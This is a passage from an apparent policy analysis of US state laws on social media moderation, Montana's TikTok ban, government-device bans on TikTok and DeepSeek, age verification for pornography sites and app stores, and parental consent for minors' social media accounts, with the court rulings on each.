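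*Free Speech Fight Over Fla. Social Media Law Goes To Trial* (Atkins, 2026) reported that the Florida case would be tried without a jury in September 2026. In the meantime, Florida could not enforce the provisions that the Eleventh Circuit had found likely unconstitutional. The Supreme Court sent the Texas case back to the Fifth Circuit, and NetChoice says the injunctions in both states survived the decision.

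### When an algorithm makes the choice

The majority in *Moody* considered only feeds that a platform's own standards help to shape. It did not address algorithms that respond solely to users' behavior, "without any regard to independent content standards." This is a large gap because many platforms choose much of what users see by predicting what they will look at.

Barrett explained why the difference might matter. If a platform's managers decide to remove posts that promote a certain candidate and write an algorithm to find them, the First Amendment protects that decision even if the software does nearly all the deleting. But if the algorithm shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like, it is less clear that anyone has chosen to express anything. She raised the same doubt about a company that uses an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and relies on the tool to determine what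 counts as hateful. She did not resolve these doubts, but the majority needed her vote for its analysis of the feeds.

Florida took up the argument when its case returned to the trial court. The state said that algorithms choose posts to hold users' attention, with no human involved. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida disagreed, because people write the standards and build the algorithms that apply them. It held that the First Amendment covers "mixed curation," in which human judgment and software both shape the feed.

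Still, the judge thought the algorithms affect how much regulation a state can justify. In his view, a platform that mainly shows people whatever keeps them watching "might well be subject to significant regulation" that would be unconstitutional in other contexts. Under this approach, courts don't have to classify every feed as speech or non-speech, but their rulings are harder to predict.

Courts have disagreed about Florida's restrictions on children's social media accounts, which apply only to platforms that use both algorithms and an addictive feature. The Eleventh Circuit had already stayed the trial judge's injunction against the law, and it overturned the injunction in October 2026 (White, 2026, *Florida wins key ruling allowing it to enforce a law*). It accepted that the law affected speech but thought the law would probably survive intermediate scrutiny. That fits the trial court's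 approach in the SB 7072 case, although a ruling on who may have an account doesn't settle whether ranking posts is speech. Laws on personalized feeds for minors raise that question more directly.

Similar reasoning could determine whether an AI model's output is its developer's speech. A developer may write guidelines and train a model to follow them, but nobody at the company chooses the words of a particular answer. If the Florida trial court's reasoning applied to AI models, the guidelines might be enough to make the output the developer's speech, since they influence answers much as community standards influence a feed. A judge who shared Barrett's doubts would ask whether a person made the expressive choice or left it to the software. Neither the court nor Barrett was discussing chatbots, and the comparison is imperfect because a feed arranges posts that people have written, while a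 chatbot produces new text.

If a chatbot's output is its developer's speech, a state that required politically balanced answers would face the same objection as Texas. If it isn't, the state would have more freedom to regulate it, though users could still argue that the law violated their right to receive information. The AI company xAI has already challenged Colorado's AI discrimination law on free speech grounds.

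### What became of the copies

CCIA's *2023 State Landscape Content Moderation* (2023) counted over 200 state bills on online content that year. The total says little about copying from Florida and Texas, because it includes bills to study algorithms and bills, mostly from Democrats, that would make platforms remove more. CCIA describes six bills that resembled the Florida or Texas law, counting matching House and Senate versions as one:

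| State | Bills | Model | Result in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 1 | Florida's protection for candidates | Passed, then vetoed |
| Iowa | 1 | Texas's viewpoint rule, plus a fee on platforms | Did not pass |
| Montana | 1 | Texas's viewpoint rule | Stopped in a Senate committee |
| Tennessee | 3 | Texas's viewpoint rule or something similar | Did not pass |

CCIA says many legislators paused bills of this kind to wait for the Supreme Court. That is plausible, but CCIA opposed the bills, was a plaintiff in both cases, and doesn't name any legislator who waited. The timing also casts doubt on the claim, because the Court did not agree to hear the cases until September 2023, and Tennessee's legislature had adjourned that April. Legislators may have guessed that the Court would step in, since two appeals courts had disagreed. But the injunction against Florida's law did not stop Arizona's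 legislature, which passed a bill based on that law after the Eleventh Circuit had found most of it likely unconstitutional.

Arizona's bill failed because Katie Hobbs, the Democratic governor, vetoed it. Party control can't explain the other failures, because Republicans held the governorship and both chambers in Iowa, Montana and Tennessee.

Changes at the platforms are not a better explanation. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and restored many banned accounts, which might have made these laws seem less urgent to conservatives. But legislators were still introducing the bills months later, and more Tennessee legislators signed on as cosponsors after the session ended. Meta did not announce the end of its US fact-checking program until January 2025, too late to affect the 2023 bills.

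For the three Republican states, the litigation is therefore the most plausible of these explanations, but the evidence is thin, and some of these bills may have failed for ordinary reasons. The choice of model also hints that legislators were paying attention to the courts. Three of the four states followed Texas, whose law the Fifth Circuit had upheld, and only Arizona followed Florida. Hinkle's study of abortion laws found a similar preference for wording that courts had approved. However, that preference was strongest when the approval came from a state's own appeals court, and none of these states is in the Fifth Circuit.

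The Texas law, HB 20, exempts sites that consist mainly of news, sports, entertainment or other content "preselected by the provider." Virginia's law limiting minors' time on social media has a nearly identical exemption, which the Congressional Research Service quotes. Virginia may have taken it from Texas, from a third state or from a shared draft. When NetChoice challenged the Virginia law, the exemption led the trial court to treat the law as content based, partly because the exemption favored content chosen by a site over content posted by users.

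## Montana's TikTok ban

In May 2023, Montana became the first state to ban TikTok outright. A federal judge blocked the law, SB 419, before it took effect, and the state never enforced it. No other state appears to have passed a similar ban. But by then 31 states had barred TikTok from some or all government devices, and several later did the same with Chinese AI apps.

### What the law prohibited

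The Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 419* (2023) provided that TikTok "may not operate within the territorial jurisdiction of Montana." It also prohibited app stores from offering TikTok there. The company or the app store would owe $10,000 each time someone in Montana opened TikTok or had the chance to open or download it, plus $10,000 for each day the violation continued. TikTok estimated that it had over 380,000 monthly users in the state, so if each had opened the app once, the fines would have totaled $3.8 billion. Users faced no penalty. An earlier draft had also covered internet service providers.

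Most of the legislature's reasons for the ban were about China, which it said could use TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, to spy on Montanans and track officials and journalists. The others were about videos that encouraged minors to do dangerous things, such as cooking chicken in NyQuil or climbing stacks of milk crates. Section 4 of the law would void the ban if TikTok was sold to a company outside the countries that the federal government lists as foreign adversaries, such as China, Russia and Iran.

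Some politicians wanted a broader law. Representative Katie Sullivan, a Democrat, proposed covering every social media app that sent data to a foreign adversary. Governor Greg Gianforte, a Republican, later suggested a similar change, but the legislature adjourned before considering it, according to *Governor Gianforte Bans TikTok in Montana* from the Montana Governor's Office. He signed the original version on May 17.

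### The ruling in *Alario v. Knudsen*

TikTok and a group of Montana users sued within days. On November 30, 2023, Judge Donald Molloy of the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana granted a preliminary injunction in *Alario v. Knudsen*. He thought the plaintiffs would probably win their claims based on free speech, federal control of foreign affairs, and the Commerce Clause.

Montana argued that SB 419 regulated TikTok's handling of data rather than speech. It compared the app to a radio that causes cancer, which a state could ban even though radios carry speech. It also cited a 1986 case in which the Supreme Court let New York close a bookstore used for prostitution. Molloy replied that New York's law applied to any building, whereas SB 419 applied to one company and took away a means of expression that over 300,000 Montanans used. The ban also stopped TikTok from choosing and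 arranging videos, which he considered protected speech.

Molloy thought the law would fail even intermediate scrutiny, so he did not decide whether it was content based. Montana said the law's purpose was consumer protection but offered no evidence, and the same legislature had passed a general data privacy law. The ban might not have protected anyone's data, since China could buy similar information from data brokers or steal it. Users also lacked good alternatives to TikTok. One plaintiff, who posted about ranch life, had 101,000 followers on TikTok and 157 on YouTube.

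The foreign affairs claim depended on the law's real purpose. Under Ninth Circuit precedent, a state law is invalid if it intrudes on federal power over foreign affairs without addressing a traditional state responsibility. Attorney General Austin Knudsen, who wrote the bill, had told legislators that China considered war with the United States inevitable and was using TikTok as "an initial salvo." Section 4 was further evidence of a foreign affairs purpose because it made the ban depend on the nationality of TikTok's owner.

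Molloy also found that the ban likely conflicted with the Defense Production Act. Under that act, a federal committee that reviews foreign investments was negotiating with TikTok, and a state ban could interfere with those talks. He rejected a separate claim based on the president's emergency economic powers.

On the Commerce Clause, Montana again had no evidence of local benefits that would justify the burden on interstate trade. The law also openly discriminated against Chinese ownership, and the state barely responded to that argument.

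Another state could have fixed some of these problems. Montana relied mainly on news articles to show that China controlled TikTok, while the company submitted sworn statements. A state with better evidence might have done better on free speech and on local benefits. The broader versions that Sullivan and Gianforte proposed would have answered the objection that the law singled out one company, but they would still have depended on which countries were foreign adversaries. A legislature could not remove the foreign affairs problem without giving up its main reason for the ban.

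### How the case ended

Montana appealed to the Ninth Circuit. In April 2024, before the court heard the case, Congress passed its own law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok or lose access to the American market. Ambarian reported in *Suit over Montana TikTok ban on hold until federal law is resolved* that both sides asked the courts to pause the Montana case, and the injunction stayed in place.

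The Supreme Court upheld the federal law in January 2025, but President Trump repeatedly delayed its enforcement while his administration arranged a sale. The deal closed in January 2026. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent of the new company, and the other large investors included Oracle, Silver Lake and MGX, an Emirati investment company, according to Montana Free Press' *The first-in-the-nation TikTik ban that wasn’t* (2026). On February 20, Montana and the plaintiffs filed a joint dismissal agreeing that the sale had voided SB 419. The Ninth Circuit dismissed the appeal as moot on September 1, 2026, according to the Knight Institute's *Alario v. Knudsen*.

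As a result, no appeals court decided whether a state may ban an app because of its foreign ownership. Section 4 may also have saved Montana money, because under Lackey v. Stinnie the plaintiffs probably could not recover their legal fees once the case was moot.

### Why the federal law survived

Like Montana's law, the federal law named TikTok, exposed app stores to large penalties, and allowed the app to continue under a new owner. It also let the president designate other apps that were controlled by foreign adversaries and posed a significant threat to national security.

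In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied to the federal law. It held that the law was content neutral as applied to TikTok because the restrictions depended on who controlled the platform, and TikTok could not have avoided them by showing different videos. The government's aim of keeping China from collecting data on 170 million Americans was also unrelated to what those people said. The Court therefore applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law.

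TikTok pointed out that the law exempted apps used mainly for product, business or travel reviews, the kind of exemption that later counted against Virginia's social media law. The Court did not need to decide whether the exemption was content based, because the exemption applied only to the process for designating other apps. Congress had named TikTok directly, and TikTok challenged the law only as applied to itself.

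Molloy had also used intermediate scrutiny, but the results differed mainly because Congress has authority over national security and foreign affairs, while Montana does not. After the Montana ruling, Lawfare noted that Molloy's reasoning suggested a federal ban would do well in court. Montana had also objected to the content of some videos, a reason the Supreme Court could not have treated as content-neutral.

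*Garland* weakens part of Molloy's free speech analysis. He had faulted Montana for banning only TikTok when companies such as Meta collect similar data, but the Supreme Court concluded that TikTok's size and its exposure to Chinese control justified treating it differently. But the Court stressed the "inherent narrowness" of its decision. The Congressional Research Service's *Montana’s TikTok Ban Goes Before the Ninth Circuit* (2025) notes that the ruling did not address a state's power to pass such a law. A state that tried again would have a better free speech argument but would face the same objection about foreign affairs.

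### Bans on government devices

Nebraska barred TikTok from state devices in August 2020, but most states acted more than two years later. In late November 2022, South Dakota Governor Kristi Noem announced a similar ban, which Michigan Public (2022) described as the start of a wave. By January 19, 2023, 31 states with governors from both parties had restricted TikTok on at least some government devices or networks, according to *These 31 States Have Banned TikTok on Government-Issued Devices, Networks* (Aschieris, 2023).

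The speed suggests that governors were influencing one another, but they were also responding to the same warning. FBI Director Christopher Wray had told Congress that fall about the risks of Chinese control over TikTok, and many governors cited his testimony, including Texas Governor Greg Abbott in the letter announcing his state's ban.

These bans are easier to defend because the state is managing its own equipment. Courts generally let a government limit speech on property it has not opened to the public if the limit is reasonable and does not favor one viewpoint. Employees can still use TikTok on their own phones, and the state does not fine any private company. In December 2023, eleven days after the Montana ruling, a federal court in Texas dismissed a First Amendment challenge to Abbott's order. The Montana plaintiffs did not object to their state's ban on TikTok on state computers.

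Universities are a harder case because students and researchers may rely on state networks for their own speech. Georgia exempted its public universities, many of which used TikTok to reach prospective students, according to Fortune's *TikTok and other Tencent apps banned on Georgia and New Hampshire state devices* (2022).

A state's power over its own affairs is also limited when it affects foreign policy. In Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that restricted state purchases from companies doing business with Burma, because the law conflicted with federal sanctions. A ban meant to protect the state's data is less open to this objection than one meant to punish another country. Federal policy also supported the TikTok bans, since in early 2023 the Biden administration ordered agencies to remove the app from their own devices.

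At least one state has reversed its policy since the sale. The North Dakota Governor's Office announced that it was lifting its 2022 ban, so agencies can now request access to TikTok through the usual security review.

### From TikTok to DeepSeek

On January 31, 2025, Texas became the first state to ban DeepSeek, a Chinese AI chatbot, from government devices. Governor Abbott's order also covered the social media apps RedNote and Lemon8 and the investing apps Webull, Tiger Brokers and Moomoo. In the announcement, quoted by the National Law Review, Abbott said Texas would not let the Chinese Communist Party infiltrate the state's infrastructure through "data-harvesting AI and social media apps."

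By mid-February, New York, North Carolina and Virginia had followed. Virginia's order, like many of the TikTok bans, applied to state networks as well as devices, according to StateScoop. BGR's *These US States Have Outlawed DeepSeek* also lists Iowa, Tennessee, Alabama, South Dakota, Arkansas and Georgia, bringing the total to at least ten states. The total may be higher, because governors and agencies issue these orders separately. Pennsylvania's Treasury Department, for example, banned DeepSeek only from its own computers. The bans in Tennessee and Alabama also cover the AI platform Manus, and those in South Dakota, Arkansas and Georgia also cover RedNote and Lemon8.

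Federal politicians again encouraged the bans. StateTech's *These States Have Banned DeepSeek* (2025) reported that Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Darin LaHood, a Republican, had warned 47 governors that DeepSeek could expose sensitive government information. The states were following an established method, but they may not have gotten the idea from Texas.

The method is harder to apply to AI than to TikTok. DeepSeek also releases its models for others to download, so an American company can run one on its own servers without sending data to China. Abbott's announcement refers to "apps," so it is unclear whether a state agency could use another company's product that contains a DeepSeek model.

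### Did the ruling deter other states?

Virginia and 17 other states, including Texas's neighbors Arkansas and Louisiana, filed a brief supporting Montana's law, though a state can defend another state's power to pass a law without wanting to pass one itself. The idea was divisive even in Montana, where the House approved the bill by 54 votes to 43, according to KSL's *Montana lawmakers vote to completely ban TikTok in the state*. Republicans held 68 of the 100 House seats, so at least 14 of them did not vote for it.

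The ruling's effect on other states is hard to separate from the federal law's. Molloy issued the injunction in late November 2023, and Congress passed the federal law the following April. Other states had the ruling but no federal law for only those five months, which included much of the 2024 legislative season. After April, a state ban would have added little because the federal ban was due to begin in January 2025.

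The delay in enforcing the federal law offers a better test of whether the ruling discouraged other states. TikTok remained under ByteDance's control throughout 2025, so states that still considered it dangerous had a reason to act. The ruling may have discouraged them, but the president's negotiations may have done so too. A state ban would have obstructed a sale that the White House was trying to arrange. This was awkward for Republican legislators and would have strengthened the argument that federal law overrode the ban.

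Federal action is therefore the better explanation from April 2024 onward, and the ruling probably reinforced its effect. Before then, many governors already had an easier way to show concern about China. They could restrict the state's own devices, often without asking the legislature or risking a serious lawsuit.

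## Age checks for pornography sites, and their extension to app stores

Louisiana's 2022 law made pornography sites liable if they failed to check that visitors were adults. Twenty-three states had passed such laws by June 27, 2025, when the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Texas's version. Most states that copied the law therefore did so before anyone knew whether it was constitutional. Several states have since extended age checks to app stores, which offer far more than pornography.

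### What Louisiana required

The Louisiana Legislature's *Liability for publishers and distributors of material harmful to minors* covers commercial websites where more than a third of the material is "harmful to minors." The definition adapts the Supreme Court's obscenity test for minors. The material must be designed to appeal to a sexual interest, be patently offensive for minors, and lack serious value for them. Adults have a right to see much of this material.

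A visitor can verify their age by using a digital ID card, showing government identification through a commercial checking service, or letting the service consult "transactional data," such as mortgage, education or employment records. Neither the site nor the service may keep identifying information after letting the visitor in.

Only one legislator voted against the bill, according to Biz New Orleans' *Age Verification Law Could Face Legal Challenge*. The law originally relied on private lawsuits. A site that skips the checks owes damages if a minor sees the material, and a company that knowingly keeps someone's identity data owes that person damages. In 2023, the bill's sponsor, Laurie Schlegel, introduced a second bill that let the attorney general seek penalties too, as News From The States' *Senate signs off on bill to punish porn websites* reported.

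A site usually estimates a visitor's location from their internet address and sends people in states with these laws to a checking service. The visitor photographs an ID, opens a digital license app or enters personal details for the service to look up. Some services instead estimate age from a face scan. The site needs to receive only a pass or fail result.

### How other states rewrote the law

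The Utah Legislature's SB 287, *Liability for Publishers and Distributors of Material Harmful to Minors* (2023), closely follows Louisiana's law. It has the same one-third threshold, ban on keeping identity data and provision for private lawsuits, mostly in the same words. It replaces the government ID option with a service that compares the visitor's details with a commercial database. It also accepts a "digitized information card as defined in this section," although the section defines only a "digitized identification card."

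The Free Speech Coalition, the pornography industry's trade association, raised a more practical problem in *An Open Letter to Utah Senator Todd Weiler*, writing that Louisiana could verify a mobile driver's license online and Utah could not. If so, Utah had copied Louisiana's option without the technology to support it.

The Texas Legislature passed HB 1181 the same year. The law reused most of Louisiana's definitions but gave enforcement to the attorney general instead of private citizens. A site can owe up to $10,000 for each day it breaks the law, plus up to $250,000 if minors gain access. Texas also required sites to display health warnings.

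All three laws include "transmute," which means to turn one thing into another, in their definitions of "distribute." The drafters may have meant "transmit." The word could come from an older statute, but it is useful evidence of copying, like the typographical errors Walker found in the fair trade laws.

Some states made the template stricter. Kansas applies its law when 25 percent of the pages viewed on a site in a month contain the material, according to AVPA's *State laws for adult content* (2026), a list kept by a trade body for age-checking companies. Wyoming dropped the threshold, according to Daily Citizen's *Pornography Age Verification Laws*, although AVPA lists Wyoming's threshold as one-third. The American Principles Project's *Age Verification Policy Brief* (2023), from a conservative advocacy group, proposed narrowing the threshold and strengthening enforcement. It printed Utah's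 law in full, followed by the group's own model bill, which came after the first laws and was meant to improve on them.

### The path to the Supreme Court

Utah's law survived an early challenge because it relies on private lawsuits for enforcement. The Free Speech Coalition sued, but a court dismissed the case because no state official enforced the law, and the Tenth Circuit affirmed in October 2024, according to Ungovr's *Utah* (2026).

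Texas had put its attorney general in charge of enforcing HB 1181, so the coalition had someone to sue. In 2023, a trial judge blocked the law. He applied strict scrutiny and suggested that Texas could instead encourage parents to install filtering software. The Fifth Circuit upheld the age checks in 2024 under rational-basis review, the most lenient test, which requires only that a law be a reasonable way to pursue a legitimate aim.

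The Fifth Circuit ruled that the health warnings were unconstitutional compelled speech, according to Tech Policy Press' *Supreme Court Ruling Shifts Ground on Online Age Verification and Free Speech*. The industry called the warnings false, including one that pornography "is proven to harm human brain development." Disputed scientific claims are unlikely to qualify for the lenient Zauderer standard. The Supreme Court took up only the age checks, so its decision did not revive the warnings.

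### Why the Court upheld age checks

In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the age checks by six votes to three. Justice Thomas's majority opinion started from *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), which let states stop minors from buying sexual material that adults may see. He reasoned that the power to set an age limit includes the ordinary means of enforcing it, such as asking for proof of age. In his view, adults have a right to see the material but no right to avoid proving their age first. He therefore treated the burden on adults as incidental to keeping minors out, and laws that burden protected speech only incidentally receive intermediate scrutiny.

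Thomas also objected that applying strict scrutiny to websites would cast doubt on ID checks in shops that sell pornographic magazines, because laws almost never survive that standard. Nobody had seriously challenged those checks.

Two earlier rulings seemed to support the opposite result. The Communications Decency Act of 1996 made it a crime to send minors "indecent" messages online or to display "patently offensive" ones where minors could see them. The Court held those provisions unconstitutional in 1997. Congress then passed the Child Online Protection Act of 1998, which defined the material it restricted much as Texas later did. In 2004, the Court left an injunction against the act in place because the government had not shown that the act would protect children better than filtering software.

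Thomas distinguished both laws by treating them as bans on speech between adults. The 1996 act offered a defense to sites that checked ages, but many had no workable way to do so in 1997. It also covered much material with serious value. Under the 1998 act, prosecutors could charge a site that had checked every visitor, leaving the site to raise the checks as a defense at trial. HB 1181 instead requires Texas to prove that the site failed to check. Thomas added that the government had conceded in the 2004 case that strict scrutiny applied, and that the facts in that case dated from 1999, when two in five American households had internet access. By 2024, 95 percent of teenagers had access to a smartphone.

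The argument about the 1998 act is less convincing than the one about the 1996 act. Justice Kagan, in dissent, called the 1998 act a "near-twin" of the Texas law, because a site that checked ages could escape liability under either. She would have applied strict scrutiny, since HB 1181 burdens adults' access to speech because of its content. She thought Texas might still win, but only if it showed that no equally effective method would interfere less with adults, which the majority's test did not require.

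### How far the ruling reaches

The decision covers speech that is obscene from a minor's point of view. Thomas wrote that HB 1181 could not apply to a PG-13 or R-rated movie. The Harvard Law Review's *Constitutional Law Leading Case* argues that the ruling will have limited impact because no other content is protected for adults but unprotected for minors. States that require age checks for social media or chatbots will find it harder to rely on *Paxton*, since minors have a right to most of that content.

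The Court also did not decide whether a site must check ages before showing its other pages, or whether such a requirement would be constitutional. These questions matter more in a state without a threshold, where a site with only a little sexual material could have to check everyone. The Court did not approve every kind of check either. Texas conceded that it could not demand an affidavit from a visitor's biological parent, and Thomas used that example to explain why rational-basis review was too weak.

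### Did approval speed up adoption?

The table below groups AVPA's 27 states by the year each first acted. The last column shows the hazard, which is the share of the remaining states that acted that year.

| Year | States adopting | States without a law at the start | Share adopting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| 2023 | 7 | 49 | 14% |
| 2024 | 11 | 42 | 26% |
| 2025 | 6 | 31 | 19% |
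| 2026, to September | 2 | 25 | 8% |

Adoption peaked the year before the ruling. Four of the six states that acted in 2025 did so before the ruling, and the other two had already started. Ohio's law was part of a budget that the governor signed three days after the ruling, and Missouri's attorney general had published a version of his age-check rule in May. Only West Virginia and Iowa passed a first law well after the ruling.

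Adoption might have slowed even more without the ruling, because the states most likely to adopt had already done so. Of the 23 remaining states, only New Hampshire had a Republican governor and Republican control of both legislative chambers in 2026. In Minnesota, an attempt to revive a stalled bill failed on a 67–67 House vote, according to AVPA.

Near-unanimous votes in Louisiana and Texas suggest that the laws spread simply because few politicians wanted to vote against keeping children off pornography sites. Earlier court decisions could also have helped produce the 2024 peak, since Texas was able to enforce its law from September 2023 and the Supreme Court refused to suspend the Fifth Circuit's ruling in 2024. But the first seven states to follow Louisiana acted before any appeals court had approved the checks.

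Court approval seems to have had more effect on the wording, as Hinkle found with abortion laws. The Missouri General Assembly's *House Bill Nos. 1839, 2921 & 3015* (2026) turned the state's rule into a statute. It followed the Texas text closely, including the fines, but left out the health warnings and required sites to use a third party for the checks. Missouri is outside the Fifth Circuit, so it did not have to drop the warnings, but a careful drafter would have seen that a court had already rejected them. Alabama's law, which took effect in October 2024, does require a health warning.

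Utah's SB 73 of 2026 went further than its earlier law. It added enforcement by a state agency, a 2 percent tax on revenue from covered content, and a rule on virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be somewhere else. Under that rule, a person in Utah counts as a Utah visitor even when using a VPN. Aylo, which owns Pornhub, sued in April, and the state agreed to delay part of the VPN rule until September. By giving a state agency enforcement powers, Utah also gave up the protection that had defeated the earlier lawsuit.

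### Privacy and evasion

Kagan objected that checking ages online is different from showing an ID at the door of a club. A website could sell the information, lose it to hackers or have to hand it over under a subpoena, and some adults will stay away for that reason. The trial court also found that the checks would cost a site at least $40,000 for every 100,000 visitors checked.

Thomas replied that visitors share information only with the site or its checking service, and that both have good commercial reasons to protect it. He added that the stigma pornography has always carried has never exempted the industry from valid regulation. The bans on keeping identity data also address part of the objection, but the Louisiana, Utah and Texas laws do not expressly forbid a company from passing the data on before deleting it. The Free Speech Coalition also complained that Utah set no security standards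 for checking services and that the transactional data option seemed to require data brokers.

Opponents also argue that the laws send users elsewhere. Pornhub had blocked visitors from 23 states by the time Missouri's rule took effect in November 2025, according to Biometric Update's *With age assurance law, Missouri joins growing list of states*. Those users could give up, use a VPN or visit a site that ignores the law and may have worse safeguards. EFF says users "just changed how they got to it," but EFF campaigns against these laws, and Pornhub's withdrawal doesn't show where its visitors went. Utah's VPN rule suggests that its legislators took evasion seriously. Texas doesn't need to stop all evasion to defend its law, since intermediate scrutiny allows a state to address only part of a problem.

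### From websites to app stores

In March 2025, Utah became the first state to require app stores to check users' ages. Under its App Store Accountability Act, a store must work out each user's age category, link a minor's account to a parent's, and get the parent's consent before the minor downloads or buys an app. Texas and Louisiana passed similar laws within months, and Alabama followed. The three 2025 laws share a structure, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *Apps and Minors* (2025), but Utah's also let private citizens sue.

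The same advocates may have helped the states pass these laws. Route Fifty's *Louisiana becomes third state to pass app store accountability law* (2025) reported that the Digital Childhood Alliance, a conservative child advocacy group, backed the legislation in Louisiana and elsewhere. A similar effort in Louisiana had failed the previous year after Apple lobbied heavily against it, so companies can sometimes stop these bills without going to court.

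The age check in *Paxton* survived because it targeted sexual material that minors have no right to see. App store laws extend the check to every app, including news and educational ones that minors have a right to use. CCIA and a student group, Students Engaged in Advancing Texas, challenged Texas's law, SB 2420, on this ground. Texas answered that a child with a phone could agree to the sale of personal data, or see almost anything, without a parent knowing.

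A trial judge blocked SB 2420, Texas's app age-check law, in December 2025. The Fifth Circuit later paused the injunction because it thought Texas would probably succeed, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Unblocks Texas App Age-Check Law During Appeal*. On July 6, 2026, Justice Alito refused to step in, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court won't block state from enforcing age verification law* (2026). His orders were one sentence each, so they give little indication of how the Supreme Court would view the law. Texas can enforce it while the appeal continues.

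CCIA sued over Utah's App Store Act in February 2026. The next month, Utah passed HB 498, which delayed the act's main requirements until May 2027 and removed the state's power to enforce them, leaving only lawsuits by minors and their parents. Legislators removed state enforcement in reaction to the suit, Deseret News (2026) reported. CCIA dropped its case in April. Companies may now be unable to challenge the law until someone sues them, according to McDermott's *Effort to invalidate original Utah App Store Act voluntarily dismissed* (2026).

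In the same session, Utah gave a state agency power over pornography sites and removed state enforcement from its app store law. It may have treated the two laws differently because *Paxton* made the pornography law much easier to defend in court.

Louisiana replaced its app store law before it took effect and postponed the requirements until July 2027. Alston & Bird's *Louisiana Delays App Store Accountability Effective Date to July 2027* (2026) notes that the delay came during First Amendment challenges in other states and resembled Utah's. Given the timing, the delay may have been a response to those lawsuits, but companies also wanted more time to comply.

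California chose a different method in October 2025. Its Digital Age Assurance Act, AB 1043, makes operating system providers collect users' ages and pass an age signal to app developers, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Children's Online Privacy* (2026). Developers must request the signal, and once they have it, they can't claim ignorance of a child's age under privacy laws. The person setting up the account enters the age and doesn't have to show an ID. This avoids many of the privacy concerns, but a child who enters an adult's birthdate will be identified to apps as an adult.

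## Parental consent for social media accounts

In March 2023, Utah became the first state to require a parent's consent before anyone under 18 could have a social media account. Other states followed, even though trial courts blocked most of these laws. In 2025, appeals courts began to side with the states. Account laws restrict a great deal of speech that minors have a right to see, unlike the pornography laws that the Supreme Court upheld in *Paxton*.

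### Utah's first laws and their replacement

Utah passed two laws in 2023. SB 152 required platforms to check the age of every user in the state, get a parent's consent for a minor's account, give parents access to the account, and lock minors out overnight unless a parent changed the hours. HB 311 banned designs that addict minors to a platform and let families sue.

NetChoice sued that December. In March 2024, before any ruling, the legislature repealed both laws and passed replacements. The main one, SB 194, dropped the requirement for a parent's consent to open an account. According to the Congressional Research Service, platforms instead had to give minors default settings that limited who could see their accounts, what they could share and whom they could message.

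The lawsuits probably led Utah to drop its parental consent requirement. It did so within three months of being sued, after judges had blocked consent requirements in Arkansas and Ohio. But Georgia, Mississippi and Tennessee passed consent requirements that same spring.

Utah also rewrote its definition of a platform. The 2023 version exempted sites that mainly offered news, sports, entertainment or other content chosen by the provider, much as Texas's HB 20 did. SB 194 dropped that exemption and defined platforms by social interaction, but a trial judge still blocked the law in September 2024. He thought the law remained content based because the new definition separated social media from sites for news, sports, shopping or games.

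### What the other states required

The table lists the eight other laws in the order of the years they passed.

| State | Duty | Covered platforms | Court rulings | After the latest ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas (2023) | Check ages; parental consent under 18 | Sites for social interaction, except news, sports, games and others | Trial court blocked it in August 2023, then permanently in March 2025 | Blocked |
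| Louisiana (2023) | Check ages; parental consent under 16 | Similar to Arkansas | Trial court blocked it permanently in December 2025 | Blocked |
| Ohio (2023) | Parental consent under 16 | Social sites that children are likely to use, except product reviews and comments on established news sites | Trial court blocked it in 2024 and 2025; Sixth Circuit reversed in June 2026 | State won; NetChoice is preparing a Supreme Court petition |
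| Florida (2024) | No accounts under 14; parental consent at 14 and 15 | Sites with content-selecting algorithms and an addictive feature | Trial court blocked it in June 2025; Eleventh Circuit overturned the injunction in October 2026 | Enforceable |
| Georgia (2024) | Check ages; parental consent under 16; limits on data used for ads | Sites with profiles and posts, with a list of exemptions | Trial court blocked it in June 2025; Eleventh Circuit ruled for the state in October 2026 | State won on appeal |
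| Mississippi (2024) | Check ages; parental consent under 18 | Sites for social interaction, except news, sports, commerce and games | Trial court blocked it; Fifth Circuit stayed the injunction in 2025 | Enforceable during the appeal |
| Tennessee (2024) | Check ages; parental consent under 18 | Sites where account holders communicate through posts | Trial court refused to block it in June 2025; Sixth Circuit revived NetChoice's request in August 2026 | In force while the case continues |
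| Virginia (2025) | One hour a day under 16 unless a parent changes the limit | Sites for social interaction, except news, sports, entertainment, shopping and games | Trial court blocked it in February 2026 | Blocked; state has appealed |

### Defining a social media platform

A legislature that wants to regulate Instagram usually doesn't want to regulate a newspaper's comment section or a chess site. It can define social media broadly and list exceptions, but several trial courts have held that an exception for news or sports makes the whole law content based and therefore subject to strict scrutiny.

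Florida's HB 3 avoids exceptions of this kind by describing how a platform works and how heavily children use it. Its definition differs from Virginia's in almost every respect:

| | Virginia | Florida |
|---|---|---|
| What users can do | Interact socially, build a profile and post content | Upload content or view other users' content or activity |
| Required technology | None | Algorithms that use personal data to select content, plus at least one addictive feature |
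| Required level of use | None | At least 10 percent of daily users under 16 average two hours or more a day |
| Main exemptions | Sites that consist "primarily of news, sports, entertainment, ecommerce, or content preselected by the provider"; games | Services used only for email or direct messages |
| Ruling on the definition | Content based (trial court) | Content neutral (trial court and Eleventh Circuit) |

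The addictive features covered by Florida's law include infinite scrolling, push notifications, autoplay video, live-streaming and counts of likes or shares, according to Orlando Weekly. A platform can avoid the law by dropping its algorithms or all of these features, without changing what its users discuss. A site could avoid Virginia's law by replacing users' posts with sports coverage.

Florida seems to have written its definition with the courts in mind. When Governor Ron DeSantis signed HB 3 in March 2024, House Speaker Paul Renner predicted a lawsuit and said the bill was about addictive features, not good or bad speech. Because DeSantis had vetoed an earlier bill that would have banned accounts for everyone under 16, HB 3 let parents approve accounts for children aged 14 and 15.

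A state law could also cover more than social media. The Ninth Circuit found a California law content neutral because it applied to sites with personalized feeds whether or not they hosted social interaction. That approach addresses the Utah judge's objection, but it also brings more speech under the law.

### Florida and Georgia in the Eleventh Circuit

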